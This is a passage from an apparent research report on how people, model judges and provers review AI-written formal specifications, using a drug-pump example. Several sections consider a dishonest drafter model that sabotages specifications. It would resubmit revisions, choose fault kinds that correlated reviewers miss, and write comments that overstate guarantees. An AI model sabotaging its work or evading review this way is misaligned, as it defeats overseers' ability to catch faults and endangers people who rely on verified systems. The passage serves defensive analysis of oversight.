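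Keeping the reviewer's model and instructions secret makes rehearsal harder, but each revised draft that reviewers consider gives a dishonest drafter another attempt. With three submissions, the chance of getting a fault past review is 16% under the same assumptions. Reviewers can't refuse all revisions, because honest models also need them, but they can limit the number of submissions and change the reviewing model or its questions between rounds.

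## Review by people

A human reviewer may know what a requirement was supposed to mean, such as whether the drug pump's limit covers emergency doses given by hand. A reviewing model can only compare the draft with the written requirement, and switching to a different model doesn't change that.

Not every person has this knowledge. Reviewers who checked Erata and colleagues' findings about specifications of old business software unanimously confirmed six of the seven about data and rules, but disagreed about screens and navigation. Whether leaving out a screen is a fault depends on how much of the old system the new one should keep, and the reviewers needed to be told that explicitly first.

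A reviewer who knows exactly what the specification should require still has to work out what the draft means. Experiments suggest that people are bad at this and don't realize it.

### Programmers judging assertions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports the most direct evidence, a controlled experiment with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and a postcondition that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written as a Python `assert` statement. Some postconditions also had a comment in plain language. Participants could assume that the functions were right. They judged whether each postcondition described its function correctly, and rated how completely it did so and how confident they were.

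The study used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition. Participants identified 73.9% of the correct postconditions as correct but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, about the rate expected from guessing. More experienced programmers did no better. Participants' average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took 97 seconds on average when they accepted an incorrect postcondition and 123 seconds when they caught one.

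If one draft in three is faulty and reviewers accept drafts at these rates, the share of accepted drafts that are faulty is

$$\frac{\frac13 \times 0.51}{\frac13 \times 0.51 + \frac23 \times 0.739} \approx 0.26.$$

The review would have lowered the share of faulty drafts from 33% to 26%.

The function with the largest gap was `common`, which returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. These were its two postconditions, with `ret` as the result:

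```
# "correct"
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))
# "incorrect"
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Of the reviewers, 92% correctly accepted the first postcondition, but only 10% rejected the second, which is wrong. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct answer is [1]. The second postcondition collects both 1s from the first list and compares [1] with [1, 1], so it rejects the correct answer.

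The study calls a postcondition incorrect if it rejects some correct result, so it tested whether people notice that a specification is too *strong*. A postcondition that accepts wrong results can still count as correct. In fact both postconditions for `common` accept an empty list whatever the inputs are, and a program that always returns nothing would satisfy them. By the study's definition the 92% were right, but a reviewer who wants a faithful specification should reject both. (Some of the people who rejected "correct" postconditions may have done so for this reason.)

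The completeness ratings are the study's only evidence on postconditions that are too weak. For the correct postconditions, Kaufman and Murali compared these ratings with an automatic measure of how many bugs each postcondition catches. The correlation was 0.18, where 1 would mean that people ranked the postconditions exactly as the measure did and 0 would mean no relation. Kaufman and Murali take this as a sign that developers understand completeness intuitively, which seems generous for such a weak correlation.

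To find out how people reason, they then asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging five postconditions each. Of these 50 judgements, 11 were wrong. Participants compared parts of the postcondition with parts of the description, traced the logic, tried examples that should pass or fail, or used intuition. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 judgements and got 7 of those wrong.

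Comparing a postcondition with the requirements part by part works if the parts correspond. The function `any_int` has to check, among other things, that its inputs are whole numbers, and the incorrect postcondition left this out. In the main experiment, 75% of participants caught the error, and in the follow-up, one participant said that the requirement was missing. In `common`, the incorrect postcondition has everything a reader would look for, including sorting, membership in both lists and a count of one, but it counts the wrong thing.

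An example would have exposed the fault, but people seldom looked for one unless they already suspected something was wrong. They used failing examples in 18 of the 29 cases in which they judged a postcondition incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a fault. People therefore tend not to test an incorrect specification with examples if it looks right. Participants in the main experiment also did somewhat worse on assertions of the form "if this, then that". This result is exploratory and only borderline significant, but the pump's clock-hour draft has that form.

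The participants got a $12 gift card regardless of how well they did, and nobody's safety depended on their answers, so a real reviewer would presumably try harder. But each item was a single short function with one assertion, and Kaufman and Murali expect people to do worse on more complex code.

### Rules that permit a loss

An older experiment, *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), did test whether people notice specifications that are too weak. Its 62 participants saw rules written in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must be true at which times. The rules constrained the blue team's robots in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to say whether every plan that followed the rules would win and, if not, whether the rules allowed a losing plan or no plan at all.

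Participants chose the correct answer out of three 45% of the time. Most of their answers were right when the rules were sound, but most were wrong when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped once they found one winning plan, although the question was about all plans. Participants earned more for each correct answer, so indifference is a less likely explanation here.

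The thirteen participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues point out that such experts mostly practise constructing rules, and that practice in breaking them, which auditors get, might help more. A follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also called *STL*, tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method. Its subtitle describes the logic as "still tricky", even when people show their work.

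Siu and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people trained in a similar logic made many mistakes translating English into formulas but did well translating formulas into English. This supports the idea that reading a specification is easier than writing one. But participants in the capture-the-flag experiment also had to think through everything the rules permitted, and they failed at that.

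### Three hundred problems in Lean

People can do better than this, at least when they have expertise and time. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for training models to write Lean specifications for programming problems, and sets aside 300 of the framework's problems as a test set. Models had written everything in the test set, and it had already passed checks by test cases and model judges.

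Each problem has two postconditions. One defines a correct result, and the other is a version that a computer can run on test cases. A theorem states that the two agree on every valid input. Wang and colleagues tried to prove this theorem for each problem. When an attempt exposed an error, they repaired the statement and then proved it.

One author with Lean experience also compared all 300 problems with their descriptions, without help from any model. For each error, the reviewer had to provide a test case that exposed it, a written analysis and a corrected file. The review found errors in 21 problems, and an attempt to prove one of the programs correct revealed an error in another, for a total of 22 faulty problems (7%). Errors affected 10% of easy problems (7) and 5% of hard ones (4). With such small numbers, the difference may be due to chance, or errors in hard problems may be harder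 to see.

About half of these errors were in programs. Between them, the review and the attempts to prove the two postconditions equivalent turned up 14 errors in specifications:

- The review alone found nine. In all nine, somebody had already proved the theorem for the wrong statement.
- Three came up both in the review and in a failed proof.
- Proof attempts alone found two, which the reviewer had passed.

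The proof couldn't reveal the nine because it compares the two postconditions only with each other. If a model misreads the problem and derives the runnable version from that misreading, the theorem is true even though both postconditions are wrong.

One of the two errors that the reviewer missed was a matter of brackets. The postcondition contained a condition of this form:

```
∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B
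```

It seems to mean that for every `i` below `n`, `A` is true exactly when `B` is. But Lean groups the symbols as `(i < n → A) ↔ B`. For any `i` that isn't below `n`, the part in brackets is automatically true, so `B` must be true there too. As a result, the postcondition rejects every output. The reviewer missed this by reading the line as its author had evidently meant it. In the other missed case, the runnable version compared distances as floating-point numbers. Lean treats operations on these numbers as black boxes, so its axioms can't settle whether the two versions agree.

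A person thus tends to miss errors in which the text doesn't mean what it appears to mean. A proof of agreement misses errors in which the text clearly states something nobody wanted. The bracket error made the specification too strong, so an attempt to verify a correct program would also have failed. A similar slip that made it too weak could have got past both the reviewer and the verifier.

In a second review, two people checked 100 specifications that had passed the automatic checks, all written by models trained with AuXSpec. Each person checked 60, and they agreed on all 20 that they both checked, including two errors. They found ten faulty specifications in all, each missing a restriction on the inputs, such as a guarantee that the answer fits into 32 bits. Random tests had missed these errors because random inputs rarely come near the boundary. The harm is limited because the postconditions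 were still right for every input that the problem allows.

These were omissions. Contest problems state their restrictions explicitly, so a reviewer can look for each one in the draft, as the programmers did with `any_int`, even though omissions are supposed to be hard to notice. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group, so it isn't clear how much their reviewers were helped by expertise, by unhurried work or by having to answer a separate question about each part of the file. The rule that every complaint needs a test case might also have helped.

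### Ratings

Some studies ask people to rate specifications, which is easier to organise than testing whether they can find the errors in them. In the paper *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 17 graduate students trained in the specification language ACSL to rate specifications for 14 C functions. Each function had a reference specification written by people and four written by different AI tools, including SpecSyn itself. The students didn't know which was which. They rated from 1 to 5 how much each specification helped them understand the program and how well it captured the program's intended behaviour.

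The last column of the table gives the average share of the reference statements that each tool's specifications matched, according to the verifier. These figures come from a separate test on 50 programs, in which the tools used GPT-5.

| Source | Helps understanding | Captures intended function | Reference statements matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (reference) | 3.99 | 3.95 | |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 | 76% |
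| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 | 60% |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 | 31% |
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 | 16% |

Raters easily recognised the two worst tools. But they rated SpecSyn, SpecGen and the reference about the same, with no statistically significant differences, although SpecGen's specifications had missed 40% of the reference statements in the other test. The 14 functions may have been easier than the rest, since Ma and colleagues chose only functions that every tool could handle. Even so, equal ratings don't show that the specifications were equally good, because participants rated their impression of each one, and nobody asked them to find errors or planted any.

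Expert labels can mislead in the same way. In Lahiri's example, the specification that experts had labelled "strong" is for a function much like `common`. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists, but doesn't require every shared element to be in the result, so the empty list satisfies it. An automatic check found this wrong label, two others, and two specifications that copy-and-paste errors had made inconsistent, all of which the labellers had missed.

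Asking reviewers for comments provides more information. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed Gherkin specifications that models had derived from food-safety regulations. Gherkin is a structured language for describing how software should behave. The participants left 105 comments across 120 assessments, 64 of them about possible problems. One participant reported 3 problems and another 11. But nobody knows how many problems there were, so these numbers don't give a detection rate either.

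### Aids for reviewers

Several aids might help people find faults they would otherwise miss. The table shows what each would look like for the clock-hour draft and how strongly the studies in this section support it.

| Aid | For the clock-hour draft | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete cases to accept or reject | "10 mg at 12:59 and 10 mg at 13:00. Is this allowed?" | Large gain in one small trial, on code |
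| Counterexamples | "The draft permits 20 mg within two minutes." | Untested |
| Plain-language restatement | "In every hour that starts on the hour, at most 10 mg." | No gain in two trials |
| Small clauses tied to single requirements | The limit stands next to "any 60 minutes" | Indirect, otherwise untested |
| Expectations written before reading | "Never more than 10 mg between 12:30 and 13:30" | Untested |

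The trial of concrete cases tested TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes. A user requests a program, and a model writes several candidates. TiCoder then looks for inputs on which the candidates give different results, and the user judges whether those results are right. Suppose the request is to find the shared elements of two lists. For [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], some candidates keep the repeat and return [2, 2]. If the user says this is wrong, TiCoder discards them. The trial had 15 professional developers. With TiCoder, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%, and they found the work less demanding.

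TiCoder's method could also work for specifications, with a pharmacist judging patterns of doses. But the pharmacist would be shown a pattern only if the candidate specifications disagreed about it. If one model wrote all the candidates and counted doses by the clock hour in each, the pharmacist would not be asked about that way of counting.

Siu and colleagues suggest two related aids that they didn't test. One is to show examples of permitted behaviour next to the rules. The other is to give people several specifications and ask which is valid, so that they can't simply approve the one they're shown. An untrusted drafter shouldn't supply all the specifications, though, because they could have the same flaw.

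People in the think-aloud study rarely looked for counterexamples until they were already suspicious. A machine can generate examples of behaviour that the draft permits before anyone suspects a problem, and ARIA's planned auditing tools are supposed to do this. Choosing which examples to show is difficult. The clock-hour draft permits countless harmless patterns of doses, and a reviewer who has seen twenty of them may approve the draft with more confidence.

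To help them review a specification, people most often ask for a restatement in plain language, but the evidence that this helps is poor. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, participants preferred rules in English to formulas or decision trees but were no more accurate with English. Contrary to their expectation, Kaufman and Murali found no significant gain from adding comments, even when the comment matched the postcondition exactly.

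Inaccurate comments can mislead reviewers. When a comment left out part of what the postcondition demanded, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% when there was no comment. That difference wasn't clearly significant, but accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments. Participants were also more confident with the incomplete comments than with none. A saboteur would more likely write a comment that overstates what the specification guarantees, such as "at most 10 mg in any 60 minutes" above the clock-hour line. Kaufman and Murali report no significant loss from comments that overstate, but the faulty postconditions in their experiment all demanded too much, so it didn't test whether such comments can hide a missing guarantee.

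Back-translation might still help people, as it helped most of the model judges, because people could compare the restatement with the requirement in ordinary language without having to read the formula. Neither experiment had people make this comparison. In both, they had to judge the formal rule itself, and in Kaufman and Murali's they also saw the formula.

The evidence for small clauses tied to single requirements is that people do well when they can compare clause with clause. In the think-aloud study, every participant used this strategy on four of the five postconditions that people had found easiest in the main experiment. But nobody tested whether people judge a hard postcondition better when it is rewritten as small clauses. Small clauses also wouldn't reveal the condition missing from the "correct" postcondition for `common` unless the list of requirements had a separate line for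 "every shared element", with no clause next to it.

Writing down expectations first is meant to produce such a list. In 31 of the 50 think-aloud judgements, people formed an expectation in their heads from the description or the comment, then checked it against the code. Nobody asked them to write it down, and the study didn't compare their accuracy with that of people who started from the code. A written list can't help with a case the reviewer never thinks of, and someone who overlooks repeated elements while reading may well overlook them while making the list.

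## Combining reviews and estimating what they missed

Two reviewers can overlook the same fault, so a second reviewer usually adds less protection than one would expect from multiplying their individual miss rates.

### How often both reviewers miss a fault

Suppose one reviewer misses a share $m_1$ of the faults, another misses $m_2$, and a draft passes only if neither flags it. If the misses are independent, a fault gets past both with probability $m_1m_2$. In general,

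$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the misses. (This is the definition of correlation, rearranged.) For two reviewers who each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09. Both miss 1% of faults if $r = 0$, but 5.5% if $r = 0.5$. In the correlated case, a fault that has got past one reviewer has a 55% chance of getting past the other.

Reviewers can work separately and still have correlated misses. Suppose a set of drafts contains 20 easy faults and 20 hard ones, and each of two reviewers catches 90% of the easy faults and 10% of the hard ones. Each reviewer misses half of the 40 faults, so the product rule predicts that both will miss the same 10. They actually both miss about 16, nearly all of them hard, and the correlation between their misses, $r$, is 0.64.

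### How strongly models' errors correlate

The available measurements come from models judging things other than formal specifications. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is similar to comparing a back-translation with a requirement. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

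$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar r} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2.$$

On 5.1% of the items, all nine models were wrong, and when they all agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, and people disagree about many of the items, so some of these "errors" are debatable. The models are also fairly old.

Newer models are more accurate but don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were 91–93% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). Pairs of models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be, so when one model was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the time.

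It isn't clear how much it helps to choose a reviewer from another company. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where models judged product labels for online shops, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found nearly equal correlations of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between strong models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Such agreement was more common when the models shared a company or an architecture, and also when both were accurate overall.

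The same study shows how a reviewer can share errors with the drafter. A model grading another model marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer itself. It therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company.

A much weaker model can be a useful second reviewer. In Hossain and colleagues' test, strong models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, which were about 66% accurate. By the formula above, two strong judges with 8% error rates and a correlation of 0.56 are both wrong 4.8% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for a strong and a weak judge. But if the weak judge is as likely to reject a sound draft as to accept a flawed one, it also flags about a third of the sound drafts.

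Human reviewers may complement a model reviewer even better than another model does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, forecasting is a different task from reviewing specifications, and the human figures come from other research.

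### Missing knowledge and misleading explanations

Models can all miss the same bug because none of them knows the rule it breaks. Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of 15 short Python functions and had AI models review every function five times without a specification. Claude caught all five textbook bugs in every run. It did worse on bugs that broke an industry convention, and it never noticed that one function interpolated interest rates differently from how bond markets do it.

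Four models reviewed five more functions. In all 20 runs, all four missed a violation of a medical coding rule that the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis. Gemini caught every time that the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft were swapped, but the other three models never did. Claude defended the swapped figures as the official ones.

These experiments are very small, and twenty runs on one bug give evidence about only that bug. Zietsman also chose the bugs to test the idea that AI reviewers share blind spots, and two of the four models were versions of Claude. The reviewers had no written rule to compare the code with. In an earlier run, the functions' descriptions stated the conventions, but Zietsman replaced those descriptions because the model was just checking the code against the text. A reviewer of specifications does have a requirement to check against,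 so the result applies mainly to rules that the requirement leaves unstated.

Reviewers can also miss the same error because they all read the same misleading explanation from the drafter. None of these studies tested this, but claimcheck's detection rate was lower when its translator could see the requirement, which suggests that such hints can make errors harder to detect. Reviewers can reduce the risk by recording their verdicts before they read any explanation or talk to each other.

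### Planted faults

Review teams can estimate their miss rate by planting faults in drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. Suppose a team plants 30 faults and the reviewers find them all. If their true miss rate is $m$, the chance of this result is $(1-m)^{30}$, which is about 4% for $m = 0.1$. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result rules out only miss rates above roughly 10%. To rule out rates above 1%, the reviewers would have to find all of about 300 planted faults.

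Reviewers can also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If they find 24 of 30 planted faults (80%) and 8 real ones, there were probably about 10 real faults, so about 2 are left. This estimate assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. Faults made by negating a condition, like most of claimcheck's Isabelle cases, are probably easier to find.

### Capture-recapture

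Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Software inspectors use the same method for faults. If two reviewers find $A$ and $B$ faults, with $C$ in common, the estimated total is $AB/C$ (*Defect Management Strategies in Software Development*, 2012).

The 14 specification errors that Wang and colleagues found in AuXSpec's test problems illustrate the method. Human review found 12 of them. Proof attempts found 5, of which review also found 3, or 60%. If review found the same share of all errors, there were $12/0.6 = 20$ in total, and 6 remain undiscovered.

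The estimate of 20 errors isn't reliable for AuXSpec, because the two searches weren't independent. The proof attempts could not have found the nine errors that both versions of a postcondition shared. The estimate depends on assuming that the reviewer caught 60% of those shared errors too, which nothing in the data supports. The sample is also tiny. Catching 3 out of 5 errors is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, which would put the total between the 14 already found and about 80.

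With two similar reviewers, the estimate is more likely to be too low. In the example with 20 easy and 20 hard faults, each reviewer finds 20, with about 16 in common. The estimated total is about 24, and together they have already found about that many. The estimated number of missed faults is therefore close to zero, although they have missed about 16.

Something like this could have happened in AuXSpec's other review, where two people checked the same 20 specifications and found the same two errors. The estimated total is $2 \times 2/2 = 2$ errors, which would leave none undiscovered, but the estimate would be the same if both had overlooked some other kind of error.

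More complex versions relax these assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) distinguishes four types, according to whether all bugs are equally easy to find and whether all testers are equally good. More reviewers also help, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four reviewers as the minimum for suitable estimates. But every version extrapolates from faults that somebody found, so a kind of fault that no reviewer can find doesn't affect the counts.

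### When the drafter chooses the fault

Planted faults and capture-recapture at best estimate how reviewers do on an average fault, but a dishonest drafter can choose a harder one. In the earlier example, 5% of honest mistakes were of a hard kind that a reviewer usually missed. Now add a second reviewer with the same strengths and weaknesses, whose misses are independent within each kind:

| Fault | One reviewer misses | Both miss |
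|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kinds | 10% | 1% |
| Hard kind | 90% | 81% |
| Average honest mistake | 14% | 5% |

The second reviewer cuts the average miss rate by almost two-thirds but barely helps against a saboteur who always uses the hard kind. If $m_{1k}$ and $m_{2k}$ are the two reviewers' miss rates for kind $k$, the relevant miss rate is the largest product $m_{1k}m_{2k}$ among the kinds that would serve the saboteur's purpose.

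If thirty planted faults had the same mix of kinds as honest mistakes, only one or two would be of the hard kind. Capture-recapture also fails, because a saboteur may need only one fault, and an estimate that one or two faults remain doesn't show whether the saboteur's fault is among them.

A measured correlation can mislead in the same way. Hossain and colleagues built test sets with a growing share of cases in which judges with a shared weakness helped outvote the others. As that share rose to 20%, the correlation between the judges fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though their majority verdicts became less reliable. A team that chose its reviewers for low average correlation could still have a panel with one serious shared weakness.

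Review teams can get a more useful estimate by planting faults of each kind separately and reporting the lowest detection rate. They should include faults that a capable model has designed to get past these particular reviewers. This takes a lot of work, since ten kinds with 30 faults each make 300, and there may still be a kind that nobody thought of. A second reviewer should be good at finding whatever the first one misses. Although AuXSpec's two searches were a bad basis for an estimate, they worked well together because each found errors that the other had missed.

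### Independent second drafts

Instead of adding another reviewer, a project can have somebody else write a second specification from the same requirement, without seeing the first. A verifier then tries to prove that the two specifications permit exactly the same behaviours.

Suppose the first draft for the pump limits the dose in each clock hour and the second limits it in any 60 minutes. The proof fails, and a search for a counterexample can find the familiar pair of doses at 12:59 and 13:00, which one draft permits and the other forbids. A pharmacist can then decide which draft is right. Most of the other methods depend on somebody thinking of such a case in advance, but this one doesn't.

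If the proof succeeds, the drafts are either both faithful or both wrong in exactly the same way. The proof can't show which, so its value depends on how likely two drafters are to make the same mistake.

Experiments on programs suggest that this is fairly likely. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, but used AI coding agents instead of programmers. Of the versions the agents wrote, 48 passed an entry test. At least two of these failed on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many versions computed the circle *through* three points when the task called for the smallest circle *containing* them, which can be a different circle. Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared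 failures. Among pairs of faulty versions in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues still recommend combining versions, because majority voting among three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This drop overstates the benefit for typical versions, because more than half of the 387 comes from a single version with 10,469 failures, which two better versions can easily outvote. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

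Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found something similar with twelve models and 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% if one model wrote all five. Comparing two specifications should do better than voting, because any disagreement is flagged, even if the wrong draft would have won a vote. But comparison also misses mistakes that both drafts share, so a different model, or preferably a person, should write the second one.

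A second draft also makes sabotage harder, because a dishonest drafter then has to choose a fault that reviewers tend to miss and that it predicts the other drafter will also make. But two copies of the same dishonest model may well choose the same fault without communicating.

Some procedures produce two versions that aren't independent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model formalizes a text, translates the result back into ordinary language, and formalizes that translation. The paper acknowledges that the two formal versions can agree even when neither is faithful to the text. For example, if the clock-hour draft were accurately translated back into ordinary language, formalizing that translation would produce the faulty line again.

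Proving equivalence can be difficult but is becoming less of an obstacle. AI agents proved the original and executable versions equivalent for all 3,037 problems in the AuXSpec collection, after Wang and colleagues had repaired 31 where the attempt exposed an error that the tests and model judges had missed. Where the two versions had separate definitions, the median proof was 112 lines long, and the median time was about eight minutes for the problems with timing records. But the models had written the executable versions to match the originals clause by clause, so proving independent drafts equivalent would probably take more work.

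A project can avoid the equivalence proof by requiring the program to satisfy both drafts. Forbidden behaviour then gets through only if both drafts permit it, which can happen even when their faults differ. Suppose one draft limits the total dose in each clock hour, and the other limits the dose in any 60 minutes but covers only one of the pump's two drug lines. Both drafts permit 10 mg through the covered line at 12:59 and 10 mg through the other line at 13:00.

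Comparing drafts won't reveal a mistake if the requirement misleads both drafters in the same way. For example, if "at most 10 mg an hour" is meant to apply to any 60-minute period, two honest drafters may both write a limit for each clock hour instead. The verifier will then correctly report that their specifications are equivalent.

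## Specifying safety in the physical and social world

A drug pump that provably never delivers more than 10 mg in any 60 minutes can still poison a patient, because the drug may build up in the body. Suppose the pump gives 10 mg every hour, and between doses the kidneys remove a share $f$ of whatever the body holds. The amount just after the $n$-th dose is then

$$A_n = (1-f)\,A_{n-1} + 10, \qquad A_0 = 0,$$

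which climbs towards $10/f$ without exceeding it. If $f = 0.2$, the body never holds more than 50 mg. If the kidneys are failing and $f = 0.1$, the amount climbs towards 100 mg and passes 60 mg at the ninth dose.

If doctors regard anything above 60 mg as harmful, they want the amount in the body to stay at or below 60 mg. Whether the pump achieves this depends on the patient as well as the program, so the verifier needs a world model. Here that is the equation and a range of possible values for $f$. A draft can now be wrong in its formula, in its world model or in the link between them:

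- **Formula:** The draft limits the amount only for the first eight doses, when even the patient with failing kidneys stays below 57 mg.
- **World model:** The draft assumes that $f$ is at least 0.2. The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover the patient with failing kidneys.
- **Link:** The draft defines "harm" as more than 60 mg in the body, but a child may come to harm at 30 mg.

A reviewer who reads only the formula can find only the first of these errors. The link can be especially hard to review. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one option in which neural networks learn which physical states a human concept such as "harm" refers to, and nobody can read such a definition line by line.

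World models should err on the side of including too much. Leaving out something that can happen is dangerous in the same way as writing a specification that is too weak, while including something that can't happen is more like writing one that is too strong.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest allowing for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\delta$ at each step, a guarantee proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\delta)^n$. Somebody has to estimate $\delta$, because no proof supplies it. With one step per minute, a day has 1,440 steps, so a $\delta$ of 0.1% reduces the guaranteed probability for a whole day to 24%. Raising it to 99% requires a $\delta$ of about 7 in a million.

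### A bound on the probability of harm

Few systems that act on people can rule out harm altogether. As an example of a safety specification, Ammann's thesis for ARIA mentions an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. One way to write this is

$$P_W(H_T \mid \text{plan}) - P_W(H_T \mid \text{nothing}) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $W$ is the world model, $H_T$ means that serious harm occurs within a time $T$, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra risk that people accept.

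Suppose an AI system proposes a dosing plan for severely ill patients, with $T$ set to 24 hours and $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 percentage points. According to the world model, 5% of patients suffer serious harm without the drug and 3% under the plan. The difference is −2 points, so the plan passes.

But the drug may harm some patients who would otherwise have been fine. Suppose that of every 100 patients, it saves four of the five who would have suffered harm and injures two of the others, which gives the same total of 3%. "Harm relative to doing nothing" could also mean harm that the plan *causes*. The probability of that is 2%, twenty times $\varepsilon$, so the plan fails on this reading even though it passes on the other. A requirement in ordinary language may fit both readings.

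Even a perfect clinical trial couldn't establish the 2%, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. The totals of 5% and 3% fit both a plan that injures nobody and one that injures 3% of patients. The 2% figure therefore depends on causal assumptions in the world model, which the drafter may have written.

Reviewers therefore have to check much more than the inequality:

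| What to check | What a draft might contain | What could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Only death and organ failure count | Lasting pain or addiction |
| Time span | A separate limit of 0.1% for each day | A 31% risk over a year |
| Baseline | "Nothing" means stopping a drug the patient depends on | A plan that harms 15%, if stopping would harm 20% |
| Probability model | The pump's two sensors fail independently | One power cut that disables both |
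| What is left out | The patient takes no other medicine | A deadly interaction with a sedative |

Data can help with some of these checks, but small risks are hard to measure. When about 5% of patients suffer harm anyway, a trial would need roughly 380,000 patients in each group to measure a difference in the rate of harm to within 0.1 percentage points. Reviewers will usually have to judge the assumptions behind the probabilities instead of testing the result.

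Another approach is to keep several definitions of harm. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, suggests that a system could learn to translate statements in ordinary language into formal ones, with a probability for each possible interpretation. This avoids relying on a single definition, but somebody has to check the probabilities. If the system averages over interpretations, one with a probability of 0.05% can add at most 0.05 percentage points to the estimated risk, even if the plan is certain to cause harm under it. Bengio also notes that a learned estimate will contain errors, and that neural networks are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them.

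### Dickson's objections and the replies

Some advocates of formal verification have made very broad claims for it. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, claims that provably safe systems could counteract all the catastrophic risks in an overview it cites, including bioterrorism, automated warfare and AI systems that seek power.

Andrew Dickson (2024) disputes this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats come from the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly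 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

Dickson considers biology much harder. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations by 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a human body would also require detailed data about its initial state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs, but he doubts that it will solve modelling and specification before it becomes superintelligent, by which point it would be too late.

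Nora Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be true without being precise. For example, it can establish that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. She calls a model that covers everything that can really happen, and perhaps more, a *sound overapproximation*. In the pump example, if every patient's $f$ is known to be at least 0.2, that is enough to show that the amount stays within 50 mg, without measuring each patient's $f$.

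For viruses, Ammann suggests modeling how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, rather than modeling what happens to the whole body. If none of these interactions can get the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This shows that Dickson was wrong to treat simulating a body as the only option. But a sequence that passes the test may still be harmful. Dickson mentions that somebody could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a person's DNA, and a sequence could also enable bacteria to make a toxin. The test also has to be right about every protein. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that guaranteeing this would require quantum chemistry, and that biologists don't know what much of human RNA does. If the model is wrong that a protein can't open a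 cell, a dangerous sequence could pass the test. Ammann has shown what a sound model of infection could look like, but nobody has built one.

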